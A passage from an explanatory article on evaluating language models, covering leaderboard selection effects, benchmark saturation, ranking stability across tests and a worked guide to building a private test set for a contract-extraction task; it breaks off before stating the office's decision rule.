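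LMArena argues that new votes after release soon remove the effect of luck, and that any lasting gain comes from having chosen a better model. The first claim is right if the released model is the one people tested and it keeps collecting votes. The chosen model is better by the standard of Arena's voters, but other users may need something different. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site, the win rate against another model rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. The MMLU score barely changed, from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge instead of human votes, so the experiment doesn't measure gains on the leaderboard. MMLU tests academic knowledge, so the model could have improved in other areas without scoring higher there.

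Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was disappointed that LMArena's first replies did not address the unpublished scores. LMArena later promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's rating as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. This addresses the luck involved in picking the highest-scoring of many variants, but the other variants' scores remain unpublished. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently.

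### When the best models score alike

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer distinguish the best models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, and their main benchmark scores differed only slightly. According to Lambert in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, those differences were no help in deciding which model to use.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common saturation is in 60 text-only benchmarks. They took the top five scores on each and compared the gap between first and fifth place with the expected chance error:

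error = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / error

saturation index = e^(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the first and fifth scores and n is the number of test questions. If the gap is small compared with the error, R is close to 0 and the index is close to 1. As the gap grows, the index falls towards 0.

The usual formula for the error divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n instead, which has a big effect. They do this because the few very large benchmarks would otherwise have almost no measured error and would hardly ever count as saturated.

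| Test questions | Index with √n, as in the study | Index with n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | Under 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | Under 0.01 |

On a test with 1,000 questions, a five-point gap is more than four ordinary standard errors, so the first and fifth models clearly differ. By the study's criteria, this benchmark would still count as moderately saturated.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study counts as high saturation, and 14 of those had at least 0.9. That count of 29 depends heavily on the use of √n in the index. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index with n instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although most of the others moved only to a neighbouring one. The ranking of the benchmarks changed little, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. The study is therefore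 better evidence of how benchmarks compare in saturation than of what share of all benchmarks is saturated.

The index also doesn't measure whether models have mastered a test. If the top five models score between 20% and 22% on 100 questions, the index is 0.99, although all five fail most of them. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and accept that, near the top of the scale, it is often hard to distinguish from saturation.

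A benchmark's age and test set size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when all the properties were analyzed together. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, but the trend with age alone was modest and not statistically significant. Among benchmarks from the previous two years, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated, but this is partly built into the saturation formula, as the table shows. Multiple-choice benchmarks were about as saturated as open-ended ones, and popularity made no clear difference after accounting for age.

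Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer. One of the study's examples is BIG-Bench Hard, which it classifies as unsaturated. Yet Kazemi and colleagues had already found that the latest models scored above 90% on it and developers had stopped reporting scores on it. The study used public leaderboards, many of them out of date, so an abandoned benchmark may look unsaturated because nobody has added the newest models' scores.

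Some of the saturation may come from pass-or-fail grading. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) rescored published results from eight benchmarks and attributes much of their saturation to it. On ALE-Bench, which uses programming contests, the ten best agents have different contest scores but tie if graded only on whether they beat the median human. Hu recommends graded credit, which suits jobs with a measurable result, such as making a program faster. It would help less with the shop, where an agent either refunds the right amount or doesn't.

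### Whether hiding the test data helped

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and private ones, whose test sets are unpublished, and they advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone. But they compared only four private benchmarks with 56 public ones. Even if none of the four had been among the 29 highly saturated benchmarks, that count would have missed the usual 5% threshold for significance, because four benchmarks drawn at random from the 60 would all fall outside that group 6.5% of the time. The researchers compared the index values themselves, which is more sensitive than counting, but four benchmarks are still too few to rule out a useful effect from secrecy.

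Saturation is also an odd way to judge secrecy. Hiding the questions is meant to stop models from learning the answers in advance, but models that become good at the task should score near the top of a private test too. To test whether secrecy works, researchers would have to compare scores on hidden and published questions of equal difficulty, as the GSM1k team did.

The four private benchmarks were also well known and had public leaderboards, so developers could see their scores and train towards the same kind of question without seeing the questions. The study didn't include any tests that a company had written for its own use, so its result doesn't apply to them.

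### What each remedy costs

Benchmark makers have four main ways to keep a test useful, and each gives up some openness or comparability.

| Remedy | What it helps against | Cost in openness | Cost in comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test set | Contamination | Outsiders can't check the questions or answers | None while the set stays the same |
| Dated or rotating questions | Contamination | Low, since the makers can publish old questions | Models tested at different times face different questions |
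| New version | Saturation and known faults | None if the makers publish it | Old scores don't carry over |
| Planned retirement | Treating tiny differences as progress | None, and it can open a private set | The series of scores ends |

Outsiders can't read a held-out set, so they can't find mistakes in it the way OpenAI's engineers found mistakes in the public tests in SWE-bench Verified. The questions may still leak, because anyone testing a commercial model has to send them to the company that runs it. The GSM1k team thought such companies typically don't train on this material, but held back some spare problems in case they did. A held-out set also protects less against training towards the format, since Spiesberger and colleagues saw gains on unseen questions from the same benchmark.

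Dated questions protect against contamination if they were written after the model's training data ended. A fair comparison of two models can use only questions newer than both models' training data. New questions also have to differ from old ones. Chatbot Arena gets new prompts every day, but Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

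Changing the questions makes it harder to compare new models with retired ones. On Chatbot Arena, for example, the share of English prompts fell from over 80% to nearly 50% between April 2023 and January 2025. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths varied by task, and changed the mix of tasks halfway through. Retiring one model before the change altered the ranking of all four, because that model was never tested on the new mix.

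The most common response to saturation is to release a new version, as Terminal-Bench did twice in the summer of 2026. Running a few older models on the new version allows some comparison with scores on the old one.

GSM1k's makers kept its problems private but promised to publish them all in June 2025, or earlier if three open models with separate origins reached 95%. This kept the questions out of training data while they were useful and let outsiders know when they could check the answers. For a small benchmark with a fixed set of questions, that seems better than permanent secrecy. Akhtar and colleagues similarly advise makers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark.

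### Rankings that outlast scores

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the earlier comparison of diversity and stability, thinks the order of models on a benchmark can remain informative even when the scores don't. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he points out that the textbook rule is to lock test data away, but the makers of image benchmarks put it online and let people reuse it for years. Accuracy figures often failed to carry over to similar datasets, yet the rankings were surprisingly stable.

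His main evidence comes from image recognition. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, but popular models rank in much the same order on it as on ImageNet, a far larger benchmark. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era from scratch on ImageNot, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

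Every design in the ImageNot experiment had the same training data, but language models are trained on different data. Hardt accepts that this threatens their rankings, because a worse model may have been better prepared for the test. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but not beyond repair. He proposes fixing them by giving every model the same preparation.

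In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) trained each of 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. They then compared the benchmarks' rankings of the models using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between benchmarks was 0.52 without this training and 0.76 with it. If there are no ties, this means that two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement for two maths benchmarks with a method that doesn't need a separate training set.

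These results come from open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and mostly from multiple-choice tests. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, and models that differ so much in size are easier to rank consistently than close competitors. The researchers excluded six benchmarks on which the extra training had odd results, such as failing to improve many of the models. The method measures how good a model could become after further training, which is more useful to a company that plans to adapt an open model than to one that will use a commercial model as it is.

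Rankings can be as fragile as scores when models have not been prepared equally. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares two cybersecurity benchmarks that test how well models rate the severity of software flaws and identify attackers. The benchmarks ranked the same ten models quite differently, with a rank correlation (τ) of 0.29 for rating severity and 0.24 for identifying attackers. They used different rules to extract and score answers, which may account for part of the disagreement.

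The mix of questions also affects how models rank. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes 100 simulations in which researchers drew sets of 1,000 questions in four different ways. When the mix changed, the leaderboard could stay broadly the same while particular pairs of models swapped places.

A high correlation between two tests can hide large exceptions. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), two tests of knowledge about Taiwan ranked 107 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97. But when a lenient program extracted the models' answers, seven models ranked an average of 15.6 places higher on the test of everyday knowledge than on the test of professional knowledge. The paper attributes the systematic part of such differences to training specifically for Taiwan. Somebody choosing a model for Taiwanese users would be especially interested in those seven.

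Even a perfectly stable ranking doesn't show the shop how often a model makes mistakes. The top-ranked model may still send one refund in ten to the wrong person.

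## Why practitioners tell people to write their own tests

To find out how often an agent refunds the wrong person, the shop has to test it on refunds. Many people who work with language models advise anyone choosing one or building a product on it to test it on their own task. They give different reasons, and some of them sell models, courses or evaluation software. One of the main reasons holds only if public rankings are a poor guide to a particular job, and researchers have only recently begun to check whether they are.

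### Work that public tests leave out

The most common argument is that public benchmarks don't test the tasks people need a model to do. Von Csefalvay (2025), who writes from the pharmaceutical and medical device industries and advises clients on evals, says in *SOYA* that he doesn't care how well a model solves Olympiad problems if it can't tell a life-threatening side effect from a nuisance. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, similarly argues in One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview* that the few robust benchmarks concentrate on maths, science, reasoning and coding, so people have little to go on when comparing models on writing, business advice or empathy.

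Even coding benchmarks can miss how programmers work. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about the coding tool Cursor, the tool's maker noticed that public scores no longer matched how developers received new models. It built its own test, CursorBench, from what Epoch AI describes as ambiguous jobs in real Cursor sessions. One test case is a stack trace, the error report a program prints when it crashes, followed by the word "fix". Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) warns developers that switching to the leaderboard's top model may leave results on their own code the same or worse.

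### Carlini's hundred questions

Nicholas Carlini, who later found the grading faults in CORE-Bench, published his own test set in February 2024. Carlini (2024), in *My benchmark for large language models*, describes nearly 100 tests taken from his past conversations with models. They include rewriting a Python function in the faster language C, turning English sentences into database queries, and explaining deliberately unreadable code. He wrote a small programming language for the tests, in which the symbol >> means "and then do". One of them works like this:

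1. The harness asks the model for a C program that draws an American flag as an image file.
2. It takes the first block of code from the reply and ignores any explanation around it.
3. It runs the program inside a container, so that faulty code can do little damage.
4. It gives the resulting image to a model that can read images, and asks which flag it shows.
5. The test passes if the answer contains "United States" or "USA".

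Carlini once wanted such a program for a programming contest. The grader doesn't check the code, so any method of drawing the flag can pass. A flag with the wrong number of stars can also pass, and a perfect drawing can fail if the second model outputs "the American flag".

He says, "This is not an academic benchmark." He doesn't care whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or memorised it, because he only wants the right answer. He also leaves out the elaborate prompts that researchers use to get the best from a model, since he wouldn't type them. Both choices make sense for a test of how useful a model is to him. But a memorised answer is less reassuring if his next question will be similar rather than identical.

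### Style and judgement

Users also care about more than correctness. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 people about "vibe-testing", which means trying a model on your own prompts and judging the results by feel. When asked how they judge a model's output, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well it fits their workflow. Most (86%) had at some point used a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The respondents were volunteers recruited on social media, and nearly half were AI specialists, so the figures may not hold for ordinary users. The 86% also includes anyone who had this experience even once, so it doesn't show how often it happens.

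Mollick tested models' judgement by asking several of them to rate, from 1 to 10, the viability of GuacaDrone, a company that delivers guacamole by drone. He asked each model ten times because answers vary. Each was fairly consistent, but the models differed widely. Grok and Microsoft Copilot gave the idea higher scores than GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 did, and Mollick would have given it 2 or less. He points out that a model that consistently rates ideas 3 or 4 points higher will steer a company in a different direction when it advises on thousands of decisions.

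The ten repetitions show that the differences weren't just luck in single replies, but a test with only one idea can't show that Grok is generous in general. A company would need to test a range of pitches, including some its own experts consider good, just as the shop needs both kinds of refund case.

### A pelican becomes famous

People who write their own tests can also keep them out of training data if they don't publish them. Simon Willison's best-known test is public, so it could end up in training data. He asks each new model to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG describes a picture as text, so a language model can write one. In a 2025 talk, *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, he said he had counted 30 significant model releases in six months and found leaderboards increasingly unsatisfying.

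The test was a joke, but for a long time better models drew better pelicans. Readers kept asking whether AI companies were training for it. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, replied that a company doing so would get caught, because he would ask for other animals on other vehicles and see that the drawings were worse. An OpenAI employee had also denied that the company optimises for SVG art.

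In April 2026, a Qwen model small enough to run on Willison's laptop drew a better pelican than Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7, which got the bicycle frame wrong twice. So he asked both for a flamingo on a unicycle, "burning one of my secret backup tests", and again preferred Qwen's drawing (Willison, 2026, *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican than Claude Opus*). This was some evidence that Qwen had not been trained specifically to draw pelicans, though he compared only one flamingo per model. He very much doubted that the Qwen model was more useful overall, and concluded that the loose link between the quality of a model's pelicans and its usefulness no longer held.

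Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, looked for such training more systematically, for about $80. He had seven models draw eight animals on six vehicles, three times each, and an LLM judge rated the 1,008 pictures from 1 to 5. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. Since some combinations are harder to draw, he also checked whether any company's model did better on pelicans, bicycles or the two together than expected from its other drawings. Of the 21 checks, one was statistically significant, about what chance would produce.

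Castillo's intervals were wide, about 0.6 points either side, so he could have missed a modest boost. His adjustment also compares each company with the average of all seven, so if all of them had trained on pelicans equally, it would have attributed the shared improvement to the picture being easy to draw. Nor can it detect training on SVG drawing in general, which Castillo says Google does openly. Such training would raise pelican scores without improving the model at other work, much like practice with a benchmark's format.

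By November 2026 Willison was calling Gemini's pelicans consistently great. In his collection, *163 posts tagged "pelican-riding-a-bicycle"*, he adds a harder prompt, for an animation in which the city of Yonkers stands up as a giant robot and stomps around New York. Google had promoted a Gemini model with a game about a pelican on a bicycle. People who abuse free trials of AI products also seem to have started using the pelican prompt. Willison presumes that they use it to identify the model behind a product, since each model family has a recognisable drawing style.

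### Reasons that don't depend on the ranking

A test set can be worth writing even if public benchmarks rank models perfectly, partly because it helps teams switch models faster. Anthropic says that when a better model comes out, teams without evals face weeks of testing, while those with evals can adjust their prompts and upgrade in days. Anthropic sells models, so it gains when customers upgrade quickly, but there are examples from other companies. In *Evals for subjective, stateful agents*, a talk at Anthropic's developer conference, Zhu and Arasanipalai (2026) described how Descript replays real users' editing projects whenever it changes models and gets figures for quality, cost, speed and errors in under six hours.

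Writing tests also makes a team decide what it wants. Two engineers can read the same specification and form different ideas of how the product should handle an unusual case, such as the shop's order of exactly $100. Writing a test case forces them to choose one. Before looking at any model, von Csefalvay asks his clients what their three most common tasks are, what failure in each would look like and cost, and how good is good enough. The answers are useful whichever model they pick.

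Shared tests help in a different way, by showing AI companies what users need. Ravi describes a benchmark as a way to organise a complaint about current models. If customers use the scores to choose a model, developers have an incentive to fix the problem. This conflicts with the advice to keep tests secret, because developers can't work on a problem they don't know about. A team could publish some examples of a problem and keep others private for its own checks, much as benchmark makers do with held-out sets.

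### Does a public ranking carry over?

The more closely a buyer's work resembles a public test, the more the buyer can rely on its ranking. When a private test is nearly a copy of a public one, the results agree. *GreekMMLU* (2026), an exam benchmark in Greek, has a public and a private part, and models' scores on the two correlate above 0.98 in every group of subjects. *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment software, compares how five models rank on its public and private collections, leaving out one of the six abilities it tests at a time. The rank correlation was 1.00 in three cases and 0.90 in the other three. With five models and no ties, 0.90 means that two models next to each other in the ranking swapped places. Five models is a small sample, but two unrelated rankings of five would match perfectly only once in 120 times.

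Both results are about new questions on the same kinds of work. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports a less reassuring outcome from a competition for agents that help maintain industrial equipment. The competition attracted 149 teams, which could see their scores on a public leaderboard. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry in each of two tracks on hidden test cases.

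| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries tested on hidden cases | 20 | 13 |
| Different public scores among them | 8 | 5 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| Largest change in rank | 8 places | 9 places |

Thirteen entries are too few to support the retrospective's conclusion that public execution scores do not help predict hidden performance. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, and most of the entries were tied because there were only five different public scores. Choosing each team's best public entry also favours entries that scored well by luck, which may explain part of the 11-point drop in planning. The planning result is still more reliable than the execution result, and in planning the public ranking was a useful but imperfect guide to hidden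 performance.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) uses this competition to argue that leaderboards should rank agents partly by how well their standing holds up on new work. It also cites an analysis of six varied agent benchmarks, in which the rank correlations between benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. The paper calls the existing evidence "too thin to confirm" its position and lists results that would refute it, including a correlation of 0.85 or more between public and new rankings in most of its proposed tests.

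*Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks* (2026) compares models that make predictions from tables of data. The top models on public datasets, which tend to be small, tidy and mostly numerical, didn't keep their rankings on company data. These aren't chat models, so the result is only an analogy for the shop, but it involves real differences between public and company data.

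### Rankings for one person

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 people who had voted at least 25 times on Chatbot Arena. The average correlation between a person's ranking and the overall ranking was only 0.43 using Elo ratings and 0.04 using the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers conclude that a single leaderboard is misleading for choosing a model.

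Differences in taste may explain much less of this than they seem to. The users submitted an average of 59 different queries each. With one vote per query, spread evenly over 20 models, that is about six comparisons per model. If someone prefers a model 60% of the time, there is still a 46% chance that it wins no more than half of its six comparisons. So even if all 115 people had identical tastes, their separate rankings would disagree a good deal. The study tests whether the correlations differ from zero, but it would be more useful to compare them with the correlation expected from 115 people who share the average taste. Both methods used the same votes, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.04 comes from the difference in calculation rather than from the users.

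Gârbacea and colleagues offer some evidence that people's rankings really differ. They predicted each person's ranking from the topics and style of that person's questions. The error was lower than if they had predicted the average ranking for everyone, by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry. But they tested this on only 18 people and chose the prediction model's design by its results on the same 18, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be on new people.

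Itzhak and colleagues used simulated users instead. They took 200 short programming problems, had language models rewrite them as a particular kind of user might, and asked LLM judges which of two answers that user would prefer. As a control, they also had the problems rewritten without the personal details. The table gives the share of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won against the older GPT-4o.

| Simulated user | Original prompt | Control rewrite | Personalised prompt |
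|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 9% | 8% | 94% |
| Intermediate | 16% | 19% | 77% |
| Researcher | 63% | 70% | 97% |
| Advanced | 88% | 95% | 82% |

The preferred model flipped for the first two users. GPT-5.1 was itself one of the judges, but a constant bias towards its own answers can't explain why it lost so heavily on the original prompts. The experiment supports the advice to test with your own wording. It is weaker evidence that people need different models, since all four simulated users preferred the newer model once the prompts suited them.

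### Results from occupations and companies

A study of office work suggests that broad progress on public benchmarks does carry over to other tests. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-building benchmarks*, had a language model write and grade practical exams for duties in finance, management and computing. Only 149 of 2,058 duties, or 7%, could be tested with text alone. On those, models released in 2024 averaged 40.5% and models released in 2025 averaged 66%. Someone who switched to a newer model because of its public scores would usually have got one that did better on these exams too. But averages by year can't help a buyer choose between two models from the same month, and text-only exams written by a model may be more like a benchmark than a job.

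Companies rarely publish data on whether private scores predict results with real customers better than public scores do. Cursor has published a chart to argue that CursorBench agrees with its online measures of developers' experience better than public benchmarks do. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) reads approximate figures off the chart and gives both CursorBench scores and online results for four models. On these figures, the two models with the highest CursorBench scores, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, have the two worst online results. Figures read by eye for four models can't refute Cursor's claim, and they may be wrong, but they don't support it either.

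Together, the studies give a buyer good reason to trust large score differences on a public test of work like their own, but much less reason to trust small differences or rankings based on a different kind of work.

### Objections to private tests

Mollick accepts that benchmarks together seem to measure some underlying ability, but he argues that the best models still differ by job, so the one with the best public average may not suit every buyer. He points to GDPval, where ChatGPT did better on sales manager tasks and Claude did better on financial adviser tasks. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the graded part of GDPval has only five assignments per occupation. A company choosing a model for its sales team could write a larger test itself.

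Private test sets are usually small, though, and can be biased because the people who write them choose the cases. Carlini's has 100 examples, while Wei recommends 1,000. It also comes from his conversations with language models, so it leaves out any job he never thought of giving to one. Size matters less when a team is looking for faults or large differences, but adding more questions from the same conversations would leave the same gaps. Carlini defends his set by saying that he tests models for his own use and makes no claim about their general abilities.

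Nobody outside can check a private test either. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, came third on several independent coding benchmarks, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but ahead of both on CursorBench. Composer may be better at the work Cursor's users do, but Cursor may also have built the same assumptions about good work into both the model and the test. Cursor has a competing model, so it isn't a neutral judge, although *Working at the frontier* calls it unusually neutral because it supports every major model alongside its own.

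A team that uses a test only for its own decisions doesn't have to convince outsiders, but it can still mislead itself. Von Csefalvay, though enthusiastic about private evals, warns that a badly made one can be worse than a generic benchmark because it gives a false sense of security, whereas other people have at least looked for mistakes in the public benchmark.

The tests also need upkeep. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* says that teams have to add new cases from what they see in use as the old ones become saturated. Mollick had to replace his test for video models, an otter on a plane, once it became too easy. He expects organisations to repeat their comparisons several times a year. A small shop that uses an agent for a few low-risk jobs could reasonably decide that avoiding this work is worth the risk of using a slightly worse model.

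### The argument over product evals

In 2025 some people attacked this advice. pmdata's *The Return of the Eval*, written after an event held by the evaluation company Arize, recalls that the consensus in 2024 strongly favoured evals. Hamel Husain, a consultant, had written that every AI product needs them, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI had called them "surprisingly often all you need". A year later, the most vocal people in its author's feed were calling evals dead.

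The critics' best example was Claude Code, which grew quickly at first on feedback from Anthropic's staff and outside users, without formal evals, as Anthropic confirms. If one of the most popular coding agents could start that way, other teams might reasonably ask why they should spend months on test sets. hacktrace's *Evals are a scam and we're being gaslit* goes further and argues that most AI products don't need evals, even though its author runs a startup that raised money to sell them. The piece distinguishes the tests that AI companies run on models in general from those a product company needs, and accuses vendors of selling something other than evals.

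Shreya Shankar, who led the study of criteria drift, argued in a September 2025 essay, *In Defense of AI Evals, for Everyone*, that successful teams that say they don't use evals are usually evaluating in some other way. Engineers who build a coding agent use it all day, notice what goes wrong and fix it. They also rely on models that AI companies have already tested heavily on code. Teams in other fields often have neither advantage. Shankar and Husain teach a paid course on evals, so she has a financial interest in the argument. Willison, who mentions the course in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* but has no part in it, calls a robust approach to evals the most important difference between reliable AI systems and careless ones.

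Part of this dispute is about what "eval" means. Few good teams do without evals if the word includes reading outputs and writing down the failures, but many can do without a dashboard of scores from LLM judges. O'Reilly's *Evals are not all you need* says that most people now take the word to mean the dashboard, when they need a process for finding and fixing problems.

Shankar's distinction matters, however, because the shop's engineers don't spend their days asking for refunds, so they won't notice a bad refund agent the way programmers notice a bad coding agent. Claude Code's history also doesn't support going without evals permanently, because Anthropic later added them, first for narrow matters such as concise answers and file edits, and then for harder ones such as needlessly complicated code. But according to daily.dev's *Making AI work through eval hygiene*, Anthropic released three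 changes over six weeks that made Claude Code worse, and its evals missed all three.

In *Walking around the app*, Boykis (2025) takes a position between the two camps. She thinks any team serious about an AI product should check its live outputs every day, and treats testing before release as a luxury for teams with the time and tools. These priorities suit a product whose mistakes are easy to undo, but they suit the shop less well, because the agent may already have paid a stranger by the time somebody reads the previous day's conversations.

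## Building a private test set step by step

Suppose an office records the end date, total sum and parties of each contract in a register. A language model reads the contracts and fills in the register, and a clerk checks every entry. The office handles 500 contracts a month and could switch to a larger, more expensive model or a smaller, much cheaper one. All the figures in this example are invented except the token prices.

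Building and using a test set for this takes nine steps:

1. Write down the decision that the test must inform.
2. Draw cases from past work.
3. Replace personal data.
4. Write the correct answers and the pass criteria.
5. Set some cases aside for tuning prompts, and keep the rest for the final comparison.
6. Run every model on the final cases several times.
7. Read the failures.
8. Decide, using a rule fixed before the run.
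9. Update the set.

The office starts with what it needs to decide, because that determines which cases to collect. It needs contracts like next year's to choose a model to fill in the register next year, and examples of the mistakes clerks keep correcting to check whether a new prompt has fixed them. The office wants to do both, so its final comparison uses 60 contracts, 40 drawn at random and 20 that the current model once got wrong. It collects another ten of each kind for tuning prompts. If no result could change the office's mind about either the model or the prompt, it doesn't need to build the test set.

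### Contracts from the files

For the random part, the office numbers last year's 6,000 contracts and has a spreadsheet pick 50. The office keeps bad scans and contracts with handwritten changes. If two of the chosen contracts are nearly identical, both should go on the same side of the split. Otherwise the office might tune its prompt on one and then test it on the other.

The past failures come from the clerks' corrections. A team without such a record can start from the checks it does by hand before each release, or from its bug tracker and support queue. Anthropic advises prioritizing the problems that affect users most.

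The office replaces each name, address and account number with an invented one of the same type, consistently throughout the contract, and changes the answer key to match. Blacking out this personal data would change the task, since the model has to find the parties. Somebody might still recognise an unusual deal from its other details. If the office has to leave such a contract out, it should draw another at random and record what is missing from the sample.

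### Collecting only failures

In *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, the programmer Edward Yang, who blogs as ezyang, describes a test set based on Carlini's. Instead of choosing tasks at random, he considers making a test case when a model fails at a task he gives it while programming. He adds the case only if a leading model failed it.

The rule produces cases of useful difficulty, since Yang expected a model to manage the job and a leading one didn't. It takes little extra effort because he was doing the work anyway. He also starts with a wrong answer and a way to tell that it is wrong, which he can turn into a grader. He doesn't mind if models eventually pass every case, because they will have become better at what he needs.

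In one of Yang's cases, the model has to convert a recording of a terminal session into plain-text frames, using the source code of a program that makes animated images from such recordings. Its version grouped the frames differently from the original. The model succeeded once Yang explained the grouping, but he thinks he shouldn't have to, so he kept the case without the hint. The successful attempt can still serve as a reference solution.

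Much of Yang's work involves changing existing projects, and these tasks are harder to save as test cases. He suggests recording the version of the code at the time of the request, or keeping just the conversation up to the point where the model went wrong. A saved conversation is enough to test, for example, whether a model still adds code that hides errors. It works better for comparing prompts than for comparing models, because another model might have taken the conversation in a different direction.

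Yang also wants to use his set to decide whether to switch when a new model comes out, but his rule is biased for this purpose. Suppose models X and Y each solve 80% of 1,000 jobs. Each model fails the same jobs every time, and X's failures are independent of Y's.

| Where the cases come from | Number of cases | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 1,000 | 80% | 80% |
| X's failures | 200 | 0% | 80% |
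| Y's failures | 200 | 80% | 0% |
| Failures of either model | 360 | 44% | 44% |

Someone who used X all year and built a test set from its failures would conclude that Y was far better, although the two are equally good. Even a model that solved only 60% of all jobs would beat X by 60% to 0% on that set if its failures were unrelated to X's. If the set includes the failures of both models, X and Y score the same again, but a third, equally good model with unrelated failures would score 80% on those 360 cases.

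As with filtered benchmarks, the bias is smaller if X failed some jobs by bad luck or if Y shares many of X's weaknesses.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured this kind of bias with 18 language models and four sets of questions. For each model, the researchers trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of the text and removed the questions that these classifiers usually got right. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining questions. The ranking depended on which model they had used to filter the questions. Almost every model fell several places when the filter was based on itself, and none rose.

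Some of the reshuffling was noise. On one set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the strongest filter, so a few questions could change the order. The models are also old, and the experiment removed easy questions automatically instead of collecting failures from someone's work. The experiment shows that the bias exists, but not how large it would be in Yang's set.

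Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters left a higher share of questions that human annotators had disagreed on. Such disagreement is probably also more common among the office's past failures, some of which may be contracts whose end date two lawyers would read differently.

Sam Bowman, who worked on that study, calls failure-only test sets "unfixably broken" as benchmarks. In his slides, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, he points out that careful selection of cases could produce a score of 0% for any system or person that makes mistakes. He recommends collecting a representative sample and checking it thoroughly, even if that means fewer cases. He still considers collections of failures useful for studying how a model behaves.

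The office therefore uses its random contracts to choose between models, and its past failures to track whether its own system is improving. Before changing anything, it should rerun the current system on those failures, because a system that failed each contract once will probably pass some of them on a second attempt. If it passes 25%, later versions have to beat 25% to show improvement.

### What counts as correct

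The office writes its criteria before the final run, so that nobody can adjust them to suit a favourite model.

| Field | The answer passes if |
|---|---|
| End date | It gives the right day, in any format. If the contract renews automatically, this is the end of the first term |
| Sum | It gives the exact total for the whole term, before tax, or "not stated" if the contract has no total |
| Parties | It names every party and nobody else. "Ltd" and "Limited" count as the same |

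Code compares each answer with the key, and a contract passes only if all three fields are right. Two people should answer a sample of the contracts separately to check whether the criteria are ambiguous.

People often discover what they want only while grading, as the study of criteria drift showed. The office therefore revises the criteria after trying them on the 20 tuning contracts, then freezes them before running any model on the other 60.

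The office also uses the tuning contracts to adjust its prompts. The standard advice, as given in a Stanford course handout, is to set the test cases aside and use them only after all development is complete. If the office adjusted its prompt until the 60 final contracts passed, the score would partly show how well the prompt fitted those contracts. Each model should get the same number of rounds of tuning, since the office has been adjusting the existing prompt for the current model for a year.

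The last thing to write before the run is the decision rule. A clerk needs ten minutes to correct a wrong entry, which costs the office $5. Switching models would cost about $600 in staff time, or 10 cents for each contract in the first year. The office settles on this rule:

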